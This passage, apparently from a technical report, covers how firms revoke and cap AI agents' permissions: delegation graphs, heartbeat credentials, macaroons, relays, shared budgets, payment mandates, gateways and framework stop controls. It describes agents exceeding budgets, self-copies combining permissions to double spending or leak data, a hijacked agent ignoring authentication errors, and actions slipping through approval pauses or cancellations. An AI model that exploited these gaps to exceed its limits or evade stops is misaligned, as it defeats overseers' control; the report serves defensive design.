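A tree cascade instead removes the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everything beyond it, which here means the research agent and the price checker. The travel agent can then no longer look up a hotel, although nobody withdrew its permission to do so. This is over-revocation, and it interrupts legitimate work.

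Suppose the firm has retired the travel agent, leaving only one path, and then withdraws its own grant to the purchasing agent. The root can no longer reach the purchasing agent, the research agent or the price checker, so all three should lose their permission. But a cascade that covers only the firm's own records stops at the company boundary and revokes only the purchasing agent's permission. The research agent and the price checker keep using a permission that no longer has a valid source, which is a security failure called under-revocation.

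The rule applies when the firm wants to end one working relationship. If it suspects a hijacking, it should withdraw both delegations instead.

### Withdrawing two delegations at once

Suppose the firm withdraws both delegations to the research agent at the same time, and a program handles each withdrawal separately. The program first removes the purchasing agent's delegation, finds the path through the travel agent, and returns an empty list of agents that lose permission. It then goes back to the original graph, removes the travel agent's delegation, finds the path through the purchasing agent, and returns another empty list. The combined list is also empty, so the research agent keeps a permission that nobody now grants it.

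The program has to remove both arrows before it calculates what the root can reach. It then correctly finds that the research agent and the price checker lose their permission. Processing the withdrawals one at a time also works if the program updates the graph between them. The firm's revocation controller processes all its items at the same time, so it could easily check each withdrawal against a graph that still contains the other arrow.

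Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs of 80 agents. Combining the separate results for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The researchers chose delegations that led to shared agents, so ordinary withdrawals would probably cause the error less often. But a firm is most likely to withdraw several delegations together during an incident, when a missed agent could do the most harm.

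### How VERA performed in tests

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. The researchers ran seven fixed workflows and 18 variations of a customer-support workflow 20 times each, producing 500 traces, or records of a run. In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent received permission from more than one other agent. In eight, the sharing crossed a company boundary.

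The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation and compared the methods:

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | Removed the shared agent in all 320 cases where it still had another source of permission |
| One-company cascade | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the right result crossed a company boundary |

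VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 of those cases. This perfect score mainly shows that the software works as intended, because the researchers used VERA's own rule to define the right result. The 500 traces are also less evidence than they seem, because they repeat only 25 combinations that the researchers designed.

A survey of 28 existing LangGraph applications gives a better idea of how common sharing is. The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code, 31 of which contained a step with more than one predecessor. Among the 18 graphs without loops, a tree cascade would have given the wrong result for 54.9% of the connections. These graphs show the order in which steps can run, which doesn't always match who gave permission to whom.

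The rule works between companies only if they have a graph they can all trust. In VERA, the company that passes on a permission signs a record of the delegation. The company that receives the permission signs a list of every delegation its agent has accepted. Withdrawals go into a signed log. A vendor can use these records to check which agents have lost their permission, without contacting a central server.

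The list of accepted delegations prevents someone from leaving out the travel agent's delegation to make the research agent appear to have no permission left. VERA's prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. With 2,000 agents, it calculated the result in about two milliseconds and checked the proof in less than half a second.

### What VERA assumes

VERA's main assumption is that one valid path is enough for an agent to keep its permission. If the firm's policy instead required both the purchasing agent and the travel agent to approve the research agent's work, the graph would look the same, but withdrawing either delegation should stop the research agent and the price checker.

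Zhu and Wang's system handles both kinds of policy. For each piece of ongoing work, it records each set of original authorizations that is just enough to support the work, and which set the work is currently using. Suppose the office manager authorized the purchasing agent and the sales director authorized the travel agent. If either authorization is enough, the system records two sets with one member each, and if the work needs both, it records one set with two members. Withdrawing an authorization eliminates every set that contains it.

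This also prevents a misuse that VERA's empty result could hide. After the firm withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, the research agent may keep working for the travel agent, but it shouldn't finish the purchasing agent's searches under the travel agent's permission. Zhu and Wang therefore require an explicit switch to an authorization that independently covers the work, and the work has to stop if none does.

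VERA also determines who should lose permission but leaves delivery of the revocation to other systems. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions an agent could still take by multiplying its rate of action by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery time. In the earlier example, those two delays came to 300 minutes for the research agent. At one search every ten seconds, it could make 1,800 more searches after the firm decides to stop it. Work already queued elsewhere may continue longer.

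Installing VERA at the firm alone isn't enough, because companies A and B would also have to sign their delegations. VERA also doesn't handle a company that signs contradictory records. Until its vendors support something similar, the firm can require them by contract to name every agent that receives the firm's permission.

It should also keep the original record of each grant, since a list of current permissions isn't enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that look identical until somebody withdraws a grant. In the first, an organization authorizes one agent, which authorizes a second agent to export data. In the second, the organization has also authorized the second agent directly. If the organization withdraws the first agent's grant, the second agent must stop in the first case but may continue in the second.

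Choi and colleagues prove that with ten agents, at least 2^45 different sets of grants, or about 35 trillion, can lead to exactly the same answers about who can reach whom. Records that tell these sets apart need only 45 bits of storage, but nobody can reconstruct them later from the current permissions.

Ordinary software should do the calculation. Choi and colleagues gave four AI models a short extract of the relevant events and asked about 16 pairs of cases with opposite answers. Each model got both answers right in at most two pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision, each model got 15 or 16 pairs right.

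### Credentials that need a regular signal

South calls revocation largely unsolved when agents can pass on tokens without contacting the issuer. If the firm doesn't know the price checker exists, it can't send the price checker a revocation. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes a design that doesn't depend on delivering a revocation.

A parent agent, meaning one that passes permission to a helper, signs a short message every ten seconds. The helper has to attach a recent message to every proof of identity it presents. The receiving system checks the signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key and the message's age against its own clock, so it doesn't need a connection to the parent or to a central server. When the parent's messages stop, the helper's credential soon becomes useless, and so do the credentials of any helpers below it.

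A helper can keep working for at most the maximum age of a message, plus the interval between messages, plus any difference between the clocks. With a 30-second maximum age and a 10-second interval, the limit is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. If the receiving system's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the limit would be 70 seconds.

Deochake also tested the design on agents that used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with settings that allowed helpers to continue for at most 20 seconds after their parent stopped. After the parent stopped, five helpers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, five helpers made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. A malicious instruction to ignore authentication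 errors made one helper keep trying, but the system refused all ten of its attempts.

These credentials stop working when the messages don't arrive, so a network fault that blocks messages for 40 seconds also stops agents that haven't been revoked. Losing an occasional message matters much less. In a simulation where 10% of messages went missing, the system wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A stolen signing key is more serious, because the thief can produce new messages until every receiving system rejects the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.

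The design also gives each agent only one parent. The research agent could perhaps hold one credential from the purchasing agent and another from the travel agent, but Deochake didn't test this. Every receiving system would have to add the check, so the purchasing firm couldn't introduce it alone.

### Permissions that agents can only narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a code from which nobody can practically recover the key. Suppose the purchasing agent has a macaroon for an online supplier catalog:

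1. The catalog's owner has a secret key K. It chooses a random identifier n, calculates the code s₀ = HMAC(K, n), and gives the agent n and s₀.
2. The purchasing agent adds a restriction c, such as "office furniture only". It calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c) and gives the research agent n, c and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The research agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove c, because it would need s₀.
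4. When a request arrives, the catalog's owner recalculates the codes from K and checks every restriction.

The purchasing agent doesn't have to contact the catalog's owner in step two, but the owner can still revoke the original macaroon and everything derived from it, because all these tokens contain n. The cloud company Fly.io does this with its own macaroons, as *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) explains. Its software answers more than 98% of checks from stored results, so it regularly fetches new revocations from a central service. If it loses contact for too long, it deletes all its stored results and checks each token again.

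Revoking n also stops the purchasing agent's own token, so it is too broad if the firm wants to stop only the research agent. Instead, the purchasing agent can restrict the research agent's token so that it works only with fresh approval from the firm's server. The firm can then stop the research agent, and anyone it shared the token with, by refusing further approvals. Approvals already given work until they expire, which could take only seconds.

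The catalog's owner needs no direct relationship with the approving server, so the firm gains some ability to stop the agent in a system it doesn't own. But this works only if the owner accepts macaroons. Fly.io, which calls itself the largest user of macaroons on the internet, reports that its customers rarely use the features for restricting them.

Some newer proposals for agents have similar rules. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) describes a credential that becomes narrower with each delegation and can't outlast the one it came from. If the purchasing agent's credential expires at 17:00, the research agent's must expire by then.

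### The revocable forwarder

An older method needs no special token. Researchers in capability security, where a program gets access to something by holding a reference to it, have long studied how to revoke access that its holders can freely share. Redell examined this problem in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), and Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain a simple solution in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003).

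Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can revoke later. She creates a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to Carol, and she keeps the control that switches it off. Bob has access only to the forwarder, so that is all he can share with Ted. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob and Ted still have their references to it, but it no longer passes their messages to Carol.

The purchasing firm could run a small relay program that holds the credential for the catalog, and give the research agent access only to the relay. Switching off the relay would cut off the research agent, the price checker and any other helper using the relay, including those the firm didn't know about. If the travel agent's delegation used a separate relay, hotel lookups would continue. The firm would get the result VERA's rule requires without knowing the whole graph.

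The relay has to carry every request, so lookups stop if it fails. It also can't take back information that the research agent has already copied, or stop company A from using another credential for the catalog. Still, it is the most practical of these options for now because the firm can build it without waiting for the catalog's owner to adopt a new standard.

### Agents that copy, replace or roll back themselves

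So far each agent in the graph has been a single program, but some agents can now edit their own code, start copies of themselves and replace themselves with a new version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) examines what should happen to an agent's permission when it does any of these things.

In their main example, an agent that may spend 100 units makes two modified copies, and each passes a check that it is no more powerful than the original. If each copy inherits the original limit, together they can spend 200. The purchasing agent could turn its $5,000 daily limit into $10,000 in the same way. Copies can also combine permissions. If one can read confidential data and the other can send messages outside the firm, together they could leak data that neither could leak alone.

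Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a record of permissions outside the agents' control and check it before every protected action. Each new version or copy gets a new identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier one. An agent can't approve its own successor. The record then applies these rules:

- **Replacement:** The old version loses its permission in the same step that gives permission to the new one. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to spend.
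- **Copying:** The copies divide what remains of the original's allowance. If the purchasing agent has spent $2,000 of its $5,000, two copies that replace it have $3,000 between them.
- **Rollback:** A restored version doesn't recover money that the agent has already spent or permission that someone has revoked.
- **Revocation:** Revoking a version also blocks all its descendants. A copy that was offline at the time fails the check when it next tries to act. It can continue only with a new grant that doesn't depend on the revoked one.

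The rollback rule matters even for agents that never edit themselves, because an ordinary backup may contain old tokens. The firm should issue new credentials to any restored agent and make sure the old ones no longer work.

Zhu and Wang tested their system on 32 decisions whose correct results they had set in advance. They ran each through two versions of the software, and all 64 results were correct. The system also passed tests in which it crashed at 16 different points. In further tests, they applied it to one modification from each of two existing self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests show the software follows its rules in the chosen cases, but they don't show how it would handle thousands of copies looking for a way around it.

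The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the check. They also cover only versions with a single parent, so they don't apply when two copies merge or when an agent gets its permission from two others, as the research agent does. Every copy of the purchasing agent would have to consult the same spending record before each payment, and the firm doesn't have such a record yet.

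## Keeping spending and action limits consistent across systems

Without a shared spending record, the firm has to rely on the limits its vendors offer. Suppose it sets a limit of $5,000 a day in each of the four systems the purchasing agent can now spend through: the payment card, the cloud account, the ticketing system (which charges repeat orders to the firm's account with a supplier) and the research agent (which has begun buying credit reports on suppliers). Each setting matches the firm's policy, but together they let the purchasing agent spend $20,000 a day, because none of the four vendors counts what the agent spends through the others.

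*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a similar failure at an unnamed technology company. Separate agents closed sales, recorded revenue, bought outside services and updated commissions, each in a different vendor's software. The agents passed every access review, but after nine months an internal audit found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan work for the consulting firm PwC and give no details that would let readers check the case, so it is best read as an illustration.

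### When $5,000 means different things

Even the individual limits may not do what the firm expects. The table shows how each of the four vendors in the example might interpret "5,000 a day". The firm is in New York, where midnight UTC falls at 19:00 in winter.

| System | How the vendor applies the limit | Most the agent can spend in one New York day |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Dollars per calendar day, starting at midnight UTC | $10,000 |
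| Cloud account | Dollars per day, but the vendor only sends a warning | No maximum |
| Ticketing system | Dollars per day, after subtracting cancelled orders | $5,000 net, with no maximum on orders placed |
| Research agent | Euros per day for each user, and two employees use it | $11,000, at $1.10 per euro |

The card's limit resets at 19:00, so the agent can spend $5,000 that afternoon and another $5,000 that evening. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent this. The ticketing system subtracts cancellations from its total, so if the agent orders $5,000 worth of chairs, cancels $4,000 worth and orders $4,000 worth of desks, the total is still $5,000. But if the supplier has already shipped the chairs and rejects the cancellation, the firm owes $9,000.

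Limits for each user can be useful when an agent acts on a person's authority. Okta describes a procurement agent that can approve invoices up to $10,000 on a user's behalf, with software checking that user's limit at the time of approval. But an agent acting for ten such users can approve ten invoices of $10,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the agent's total approvals.

Limits on actions have the same problem. One email provider may count a message to 40 suppliers as one email, and another may count it as 40.

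The firm should therefore write out its limit in full before configuring anything. For example, all copies of the purchasing agent together may commit at most 5,000 US dollars per calendar day, New York time, including tax and before refunds, and the system must block any purchase that would exceed this total. The firm can then ask each vendor which parts of this rule its product can enforce.

### The Flash Crash and common price limits

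Separate limits can also push activity from one system into another. If the card company refuses a laptop order, an agent still trying to get laptops may schedule the order in the ticketing system instead. US stock exchanges may have had a similar problem during the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010.

*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes how prices that were already falling that day dropped more than another 5% within minutes shortly after 2:30 p.m., then recovered about as fast. Most securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but about 14% fell by more than that, and some traded at one cent.

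The same US stocks traded on many exchanges and other venues, each with its own rules for a sudden fall. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move, to give more buyers or sellers time to arrive. Other venues continued as normal, so traders could send orders there for immediate execution, even if few buyers were left. Two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a related exchange. A "self-help" rule allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

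The regulators' staff offered the mismatch as a hypothesis. Some people thought the NYSE's slowdowns had made prices fall further by sending orders elsewhere, while others thought the slowdowns had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The final report, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, discusses the slowdowns and self-help under "additional factors", so they shouldn't be called the established cause of the crash.

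Regulators nevertheless replaced the separate rules with common ones. They first approved temporary trading pauses for individual stocks. The SEC then approved a longer-term plan on May 31, 2012, according to Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012) in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*. Under this plan, a stock can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for stocks in the main indexes and 10% for most others, according to Mondaq's *SEC Addresses Extraordinary Volatility in Stock Market*. A large company's stock averaging $40 could therefore trade only between $38 and $42. If no trade is possible within the band for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Every trading venue has to prevent trades outside the band, according to Compliance Week. The NYSE retired its own slowdowns, although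 it believed they had helped, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

The purchasing firm can't copy this solution. A common price band works because every venue can compare a trade with the same public price, but a budget is a running total, so four vendors that each applied a $5,000 limit would still allow $20,000 in total. The exchanges also had a regulator that could approve one rule for all of them, while no one can require the firm's vendors to share its budget. A pause in trading gives buyers time to return, but a pause in buying office supplies has no similar benefit. The two cases do share the risk that a limit in one system moves activity to another, so the firm has to count spending across all four vendors.

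### Three ways to share one budget

The most exact method is a central counter, a single record of how much of the $5,000 remains. Before each purchase, the program making it requests the amount, and the counter deducts it if enough remains or rejects the request if not. The check and the deduction must happen as one step. Suppose $500 remains and two programs each try to spend $400. If both checks happen before either deduction, both purchases go through and the agent exceeds its budget by $300.

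*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of AI agents exceeding their budgets, from 21 software projects. The reports come from public complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. Khan also ran an experiment in which agents shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock (a mechanism that makes programs take turns) and in none with a properly locked counter. The wider catalog includes 11 cases of this kind of collision between agents. The experiment is good evidence that a shared counter needs a lock.

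If the firm's programs can't reach the central counter, they must either refuse purchases or risk exceeding the limit. The counter also covers only purchases that pass through software the firm controls, such as a gateway, because the card company won't check the counter on its own.

Local counters don't depend on one machine. Each system keeps its own copy of the total, adds its own purchases immediately, regularly exchanges figures with the others, and stops when its copy reaches the limit. The risk is that the copies are slightly out of date. Suppose there are *n* systems, each spends at most *r* dollars a minute, and a purchase takes at most *d* minutes to appear in every copy. When the true total reaches $5,000, some copies are still lower, so those systems keep spending. Within *d* minutes every copy includes everything spent up to that moment, and all the systems stop. Each can spend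 at most *r × d* in the meantime, so:

*overshoot ≤ n × r × d*

If four systems each let the agent spend $100 a minute and their figures are five minutes out of date, the agent can exceed the $5,000 limit by at most 4 × $100 × 5 = $2,000, for a total of $7,000. The firm could lower the shared limit to $3,000 to keep the worst case at $5,000, but on most days the agent would stop before spending the full $5,000. Exchanging figures faster, so that the delay falls to one minute, would reduce the maximum overshoot to $400.

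This bound holds only if something enforces the rate and the delay. Four systems that each place a $3,000 order at the same moment would spend $12,000 before any of them could update the others. If the systems lose contact at the start of the day, each will keep spending until its own copy reaches $5,000. At $100 a minute this takes 50 minutes, and the total is again $20,000. A system should therefore stop spending when an update is overdue.

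Fixed shares need no communication between the systems. If the firm gives each of the four systems $1,250, the total can't exceed $5,000 as long as every vendor blocks spending at its limit. But the card company would refuse a $1,500 laptop purchase even if the agent had spent none of the $5,000 that day.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what groups of agents consume, suggests dividing a budget equally, by expected task size, or by negotiation, and typically keeping 10–15% in reserve. With a 10% reserve, the firm has $4,500 to divide. If it expects the card, cloud account, ticketing system and research agent to need money in the ratio 4:3:2:1, their shares are $1,800, $1,350, $900 and $450. When an agent finishes, its unspent money returns to a common pool. But to move money between vendors, the firm must lower one vendor's limit and confirm the change before it raises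 another's.

Software that divides budgets can have its own errors. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget, so two agents can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent. It also failed to enforce a dollar budget that had run out. The next version fixed both faults, but the firm should test for them in any counter it builds or buys.

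The purchasing firm can combine these designs. It can't make the ticketing vendor or the research agent's company check its counter, so it gives each a fixed share of $500 and asks both to block spending above that. A central counter on the firm's server limits combined spending through the card and the cloud account to the remaining $4,000. The firm also lowers the card company's own limit to $4,000, in case someone uses the card key without going through the counter.

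### Reserving money before the final price is known

The agent often doesn't know exactly what a purchase will cost. A supplier may add shipping, and the cost of a cloud machine depends on how long it runs. The counter can handle this by reserving the most the purchase could cost. Suppose the agent orders monitors for about $900:

1. The counter reserves $1,000, so no other purchase can use that money.
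2. The firm's program sends the order.
3. If the final price is $940, the counter records $940 as spent and releases $60.
4. If the supplier confirms that it never started the order, the counter releases all $1,000.
5. If the outcome is unclear, the counter treats all $1,000 as spent until someone establishes what happened.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses similar rules. It also separates a reservation from a preliminary check, which rejects purchases that clearly don't fit but holds no money. The counter shouldn't release a reservation just because an hour has passed, since the supplier may still charge the card.

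Reserving too much causes unnecessary refusals. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what AI model calls actually cost. For a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, it would hold about $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. A more precise method reserved close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

Suppose staff stop the agent after step one but before the final price arrives. If the program hasn't sent the order, it must not send it, and the counter can release the reserved money. If the supplier has the order but hasn't collected payment, the firm should ask both the supplier and the card company to cancel, and keep the money reserved until they confirm. Deleting the card key may not stop the payment, because the supplier may already have approval to collect it when it ships the monitors. If the payment has gone through, the counter records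 it, and the firm must seek a refund.

Revocation should block new reservations but still let the counter record what happened to old ones. The program that reports final prices needs its own credential, because if it used the agent's, revoking that credential would also stop the reports. An accounting failure can't undo a purchase, so *Agent libOS* keeps the unresolved reservation on record for someone to settle later.

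### From a reached limit to a stop

When the agent's spending reaches $5,000, the counter should refuse further purchases but leave the agent's other access unchanged. A busy day can use up the budget, so reaching the limit isn't evidence of a fault. Repeated attempts after a refusal are more suspicious, as is a sudden rise in the rate of spending. If four systems each start spending $100 a minute, the daily limit stops them after 12.5 minutes, while a limit of $500 in any five minutes would stop them after 75 seconds. Unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, this rate limit should be connected to the firm's revocation controller, so that reaching it withdraws the agent's credentials.

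A sudden stop can also waste money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that usage limits can interrupt a task after the user has paid for the unfinished work. A warning at $4,000 would give the office manager time to decide whether to raise the limit. For larger tasks, the firm could reserve the whole cost at the start, so the agent doesn't buy 20 desks and then run out of money for the chairs.

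The agent must not be able to raise its own limit. The office manager should be able to raise it after checking what used up the budget, preferably by a set amount that expires at midnight. This is better than setting the counter back to zero, which would erase the record of what the agent had spent that day. An automatic reset at midnight is fine after a busy day, but if a fault is suspected, a person should have to approve the restart. Otherwise, the agent will resume spending while everyone is asleep.

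A lower limit stops a faulty agent sooner but interrupts legitimate purchases more often. Suppose the firm is considering $3,000 instead of $5,000. If legitimate spending passes $3,000 on four days a month and each interruption costs $200 in staff time, the lower limit costs $800 a month. It saves $2,000 each time a fault would otherwise have used the whole budget, so it is worth having only if such faults happen more than once every two and a half months. The firm won't know that rate for a new agent, so it should start with the lower limit and raise it as it gathers evidence. It should accept many more false alarms for actions it can't reverse, such as sending out customer records.

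### Card controls and agent payment protocols in late 2026

Payment companies can already enforce some of these limits. Eco's *AI Agent Spend Controls* describes a finance lead who creates three virtual cards so an agent can renew three software subscriptions. Each card works once, at one merchant, up to a set amount. The card issuer enforces these rules, so they still apply if someone hijacks the agent. Each card is also a fixed share of the total budget, so three cards capped at $500 each can't spend more than $1,500 altogether.

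Newer protocols carry proof of what a person authorized an agent to buy. BlindPay's *Agent Payment Protocols Compared* lists three competing protocols: Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and Coinbase's x402. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates version 0.2 to April 2026 and notes that AP2 doesn't move money itself, so a card network or another payment system still has to.

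AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains how an agent can buy something while the user is away. The user first signs an "open mandate", a record of the limits on the purchase. When the agent has found something suitable, its software signs a "closed mandate" for that particular purchase, and the other companies check it against the user's limits. Several companies share the work of enforcement:

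| Limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|
| Amount and merchant on a virtual card | Card issuer |
| Size of a payment, who may receive it, and total spending under one AP2 mandate | The company that supplies the payment credential and, where involved, the card network |
| Which products the agent may buy, and where | Merchant |
| An instruction to search without buying | Usually only the agent provider |
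| Total across all cards, mandates and the cloud account | Nobody, unless the firm does it |

PayPal adds that the card issuer and network still apply their standard risk models, with the mandate as extra information.

AP2's budget limit applies to the running total spent under a single mandate in a single currency, so two $5,000 mandates allow $10,000. The total covers the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each day. To enforce a daily limit, the firm would have to sign a new mandate every morning that expires at midnight. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't settle what the research agent may spend on the firm's behalf.

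A hijacked agent might also try to approve several purchases under the same mandate at once. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hijacking, yet it makes the AI-driven part of the agent responsible for waiting for a rejection of one purchase before signing another that overlaps it. AP2 requires protection against the AI model altering these rejections, but a hijacked agent could sign without waiting for one. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so the firm should ask whether its own does.

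The units of a spending limit also need checking. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50. A system that reads this as dollars would allow 100 times as much as one that reads it as cents.

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) proposes a way to connect the records that different companies keep of an agent's purchase. For example, a user might tell an agent to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, and the agent might buy one anyway. The retailer would have a valid order and the payment service a valid charge, but only the agent provider would have the instruction not to buy. Under Luitel's proposal, each task would have a short-lived random reference that appears in every participating company's records. The agent provider would sign a record linking that reference to the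 user, the agent and the approved limits, and the retailer would check the limits before completing the sale. If one agent passed the task to another, the reference and limits would stay the same.

This would let the purchasing firm add up the cost of one task across several vendors, including anything the research agent bought. But the reference is only a label, so someone would still have to keep the running total and refuse any purchase that would push it over the limit. Companies are also under little pressure to adopt the idea. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, calls for standards on proving that a user delegated authority to an agent and on recording what the agent does. But Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

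The firm can build a simpler version itself. Many order forms have a field for a purchase-order number, so the firm's program can put a task reference there and compare the invoices with the counter each night. An invoice with no matching entry in the counter would reveal a purchase that bypassed it.

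## Checking every action at a common gateway

If a purchase bypasses the counter, the nightly invoice comparison reveals it only after the firm owes the money. To prevent such purchases, the firm can expand the relay suggested earlier for the supplier catalog into a gateway that holds the credentials for every vendor and checks each action before forwarding it. The agent then has no credential of its own that a vendor would accept, so the gateway is about as close to a master switch as the firm can get without its vendors' help.

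*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft standard that expired in September, describes this design. Where vendors support it, Hartman prefers that the gateway give the agent a short-lived token for contacting the vendor directly, so that not every request has to pass through an extra machine. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes a gateway sold by the software company Solo.io. Posta argues that only the design without tokens really works for agents today, because nobody can trick an agent into handing over a credential it doesn't have. That design is also better for stopping an agent, because the gateway can refuse the next request, whereas a token the agent already holds may work until it expires.

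### One payment before and after a stop

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay a $940 invoice:

1. The agent's program sends the gateway the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. It identifies itself with a session token that only the gateway accepts.
2. The gateway checks whether anyone has stopped the agent, whether it has already paid this invoice, and whether the payment needs approval.
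3. The gateway reserves $940 in the spending counter.
4. The gateway adds the card key and sends the request to the card company.
5. The card company makes the payment and replies. The gateway records the result and passes the reply to the agent without the key.

At 10:00 the office manager stops the agent by changing one record in the gateway. At 10:01 the agent tries to pay another invoice. The gateway finds the changed record in step two and refuses the payment, so the card company never receives the request. The card key remains valid, and the accounting program can keep using it through the gateway.

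A payment that had just passed step two at 10:00 could still go through. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) narrows this gap by checking each action again just before sending it. The final check and the stop order use the same lock, so a stop can't take effect unnoticed between the check and sending, though no gateway can recall a request it has already sent.

The gateway would cut the card's exposure window from 25 minutes to just over ten, or from 150 payments to about 60. Staff would spend nearly all of the remaining time deciding. The email window would fall from 72 minutes to about ten. The agent's overall window would still be 310 minutes, because the research agent doesn't use the gateway.

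A gateway can also block some of an agent's actions without stopping the whole agent. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a home assistant read a corrupted schedule and sent 13 wrong commands to a lamp after the alert. Blocking the schedule at that point prevented none of them. Blocking every device command prevented all 13, but also disabled a separate, working automation program. *Airlock*, which records what each agent has read, blocked only the assistant's lamp commands. The assistant still gave users wrong answers because the corrupted schedule remained in its memory.

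### Stop controls inside agent frameworks

The firm might hope to use the stop controls in its agent framework, the software library that runs the agent's steps, instead of building a gateway. Developers can usually pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

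| Control | What people assume | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No consequential action happens between the pause and the decision | Another action in the same step went through in all five frameworks that can ask before acting |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | In the same five, the action could already have happened |
| Resuming after a pause | Each action happens only once | LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated actions; the three others tested did not |
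| Cancellation | Nothing happens after the framework reports that the run has stopped | In all six, at least one kind of tool could still complete its action |
| Timeout | Nothing happens after the deadline | Late actions went through in four of the six |

CrewAI is the exception on approval because its review happens only after a tool has run. Khan notes that the frameworks' names and documentation imply these guarantees without formally promising them, so some of the failures may be deliberate design choices.

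Khan's tests used ordinary functions in place of an AI model's decisions. For each failure, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it. Each simulated action added an entry to a log, and Khan had decided in advance what would count as a failure. The results were the same in at least three computing environments. Because no model was involved, they are strong evidence that the failures come from the frameworks.

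The approval failure is the most serious. Suppose that in a single step the purchasing agent requests approval for a laptop order and emails the supplier to confirm it. The framework pauses the branch waiting for approval but runs the one that sends the email. By the time the office manager clicks "reject", the supplier has the confirmation. Rejecting the order faster wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the framework can accept a decision.

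Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran alongside an approval request in the same step went through during the pause, but none of the 363 actions placed after the approval on the same path did. A developer can therefore prevent the failure by putting every risky action behind its own approval, but must do so correctly every time.

Khan then ran four live models in LangGraph, 300 times each, in a workflow with the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action went through during the pause for approval in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another action, the consequential one happened before anyone could reject it.

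Khan measured the 18% rate on three tasks chosen because they were likely to trigger the failure, and newer models have replaced some of those tested, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. On a separate customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the 71 relevant turns, but GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 relevant turns. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action going through while someone was deciding. The failure is probably rare today, though it could become common if agents do more things at once.

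Switching to a different kind of framework solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a workflow engine that records each step so it can recover from crashes, prevented repeated actions in Khan's tests. Other actions still went through during a pause, and some finished after a cancellation or timeout. In November, Zhan and colleagues reviewed the documentation and code of newer framework versions, without repeating Khan's tests, and found that checks before an action still run inside the agent's own process. They also note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, lets a tool ignore a cancellation.

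### A gate outside the framework

Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. It enforces four rules:
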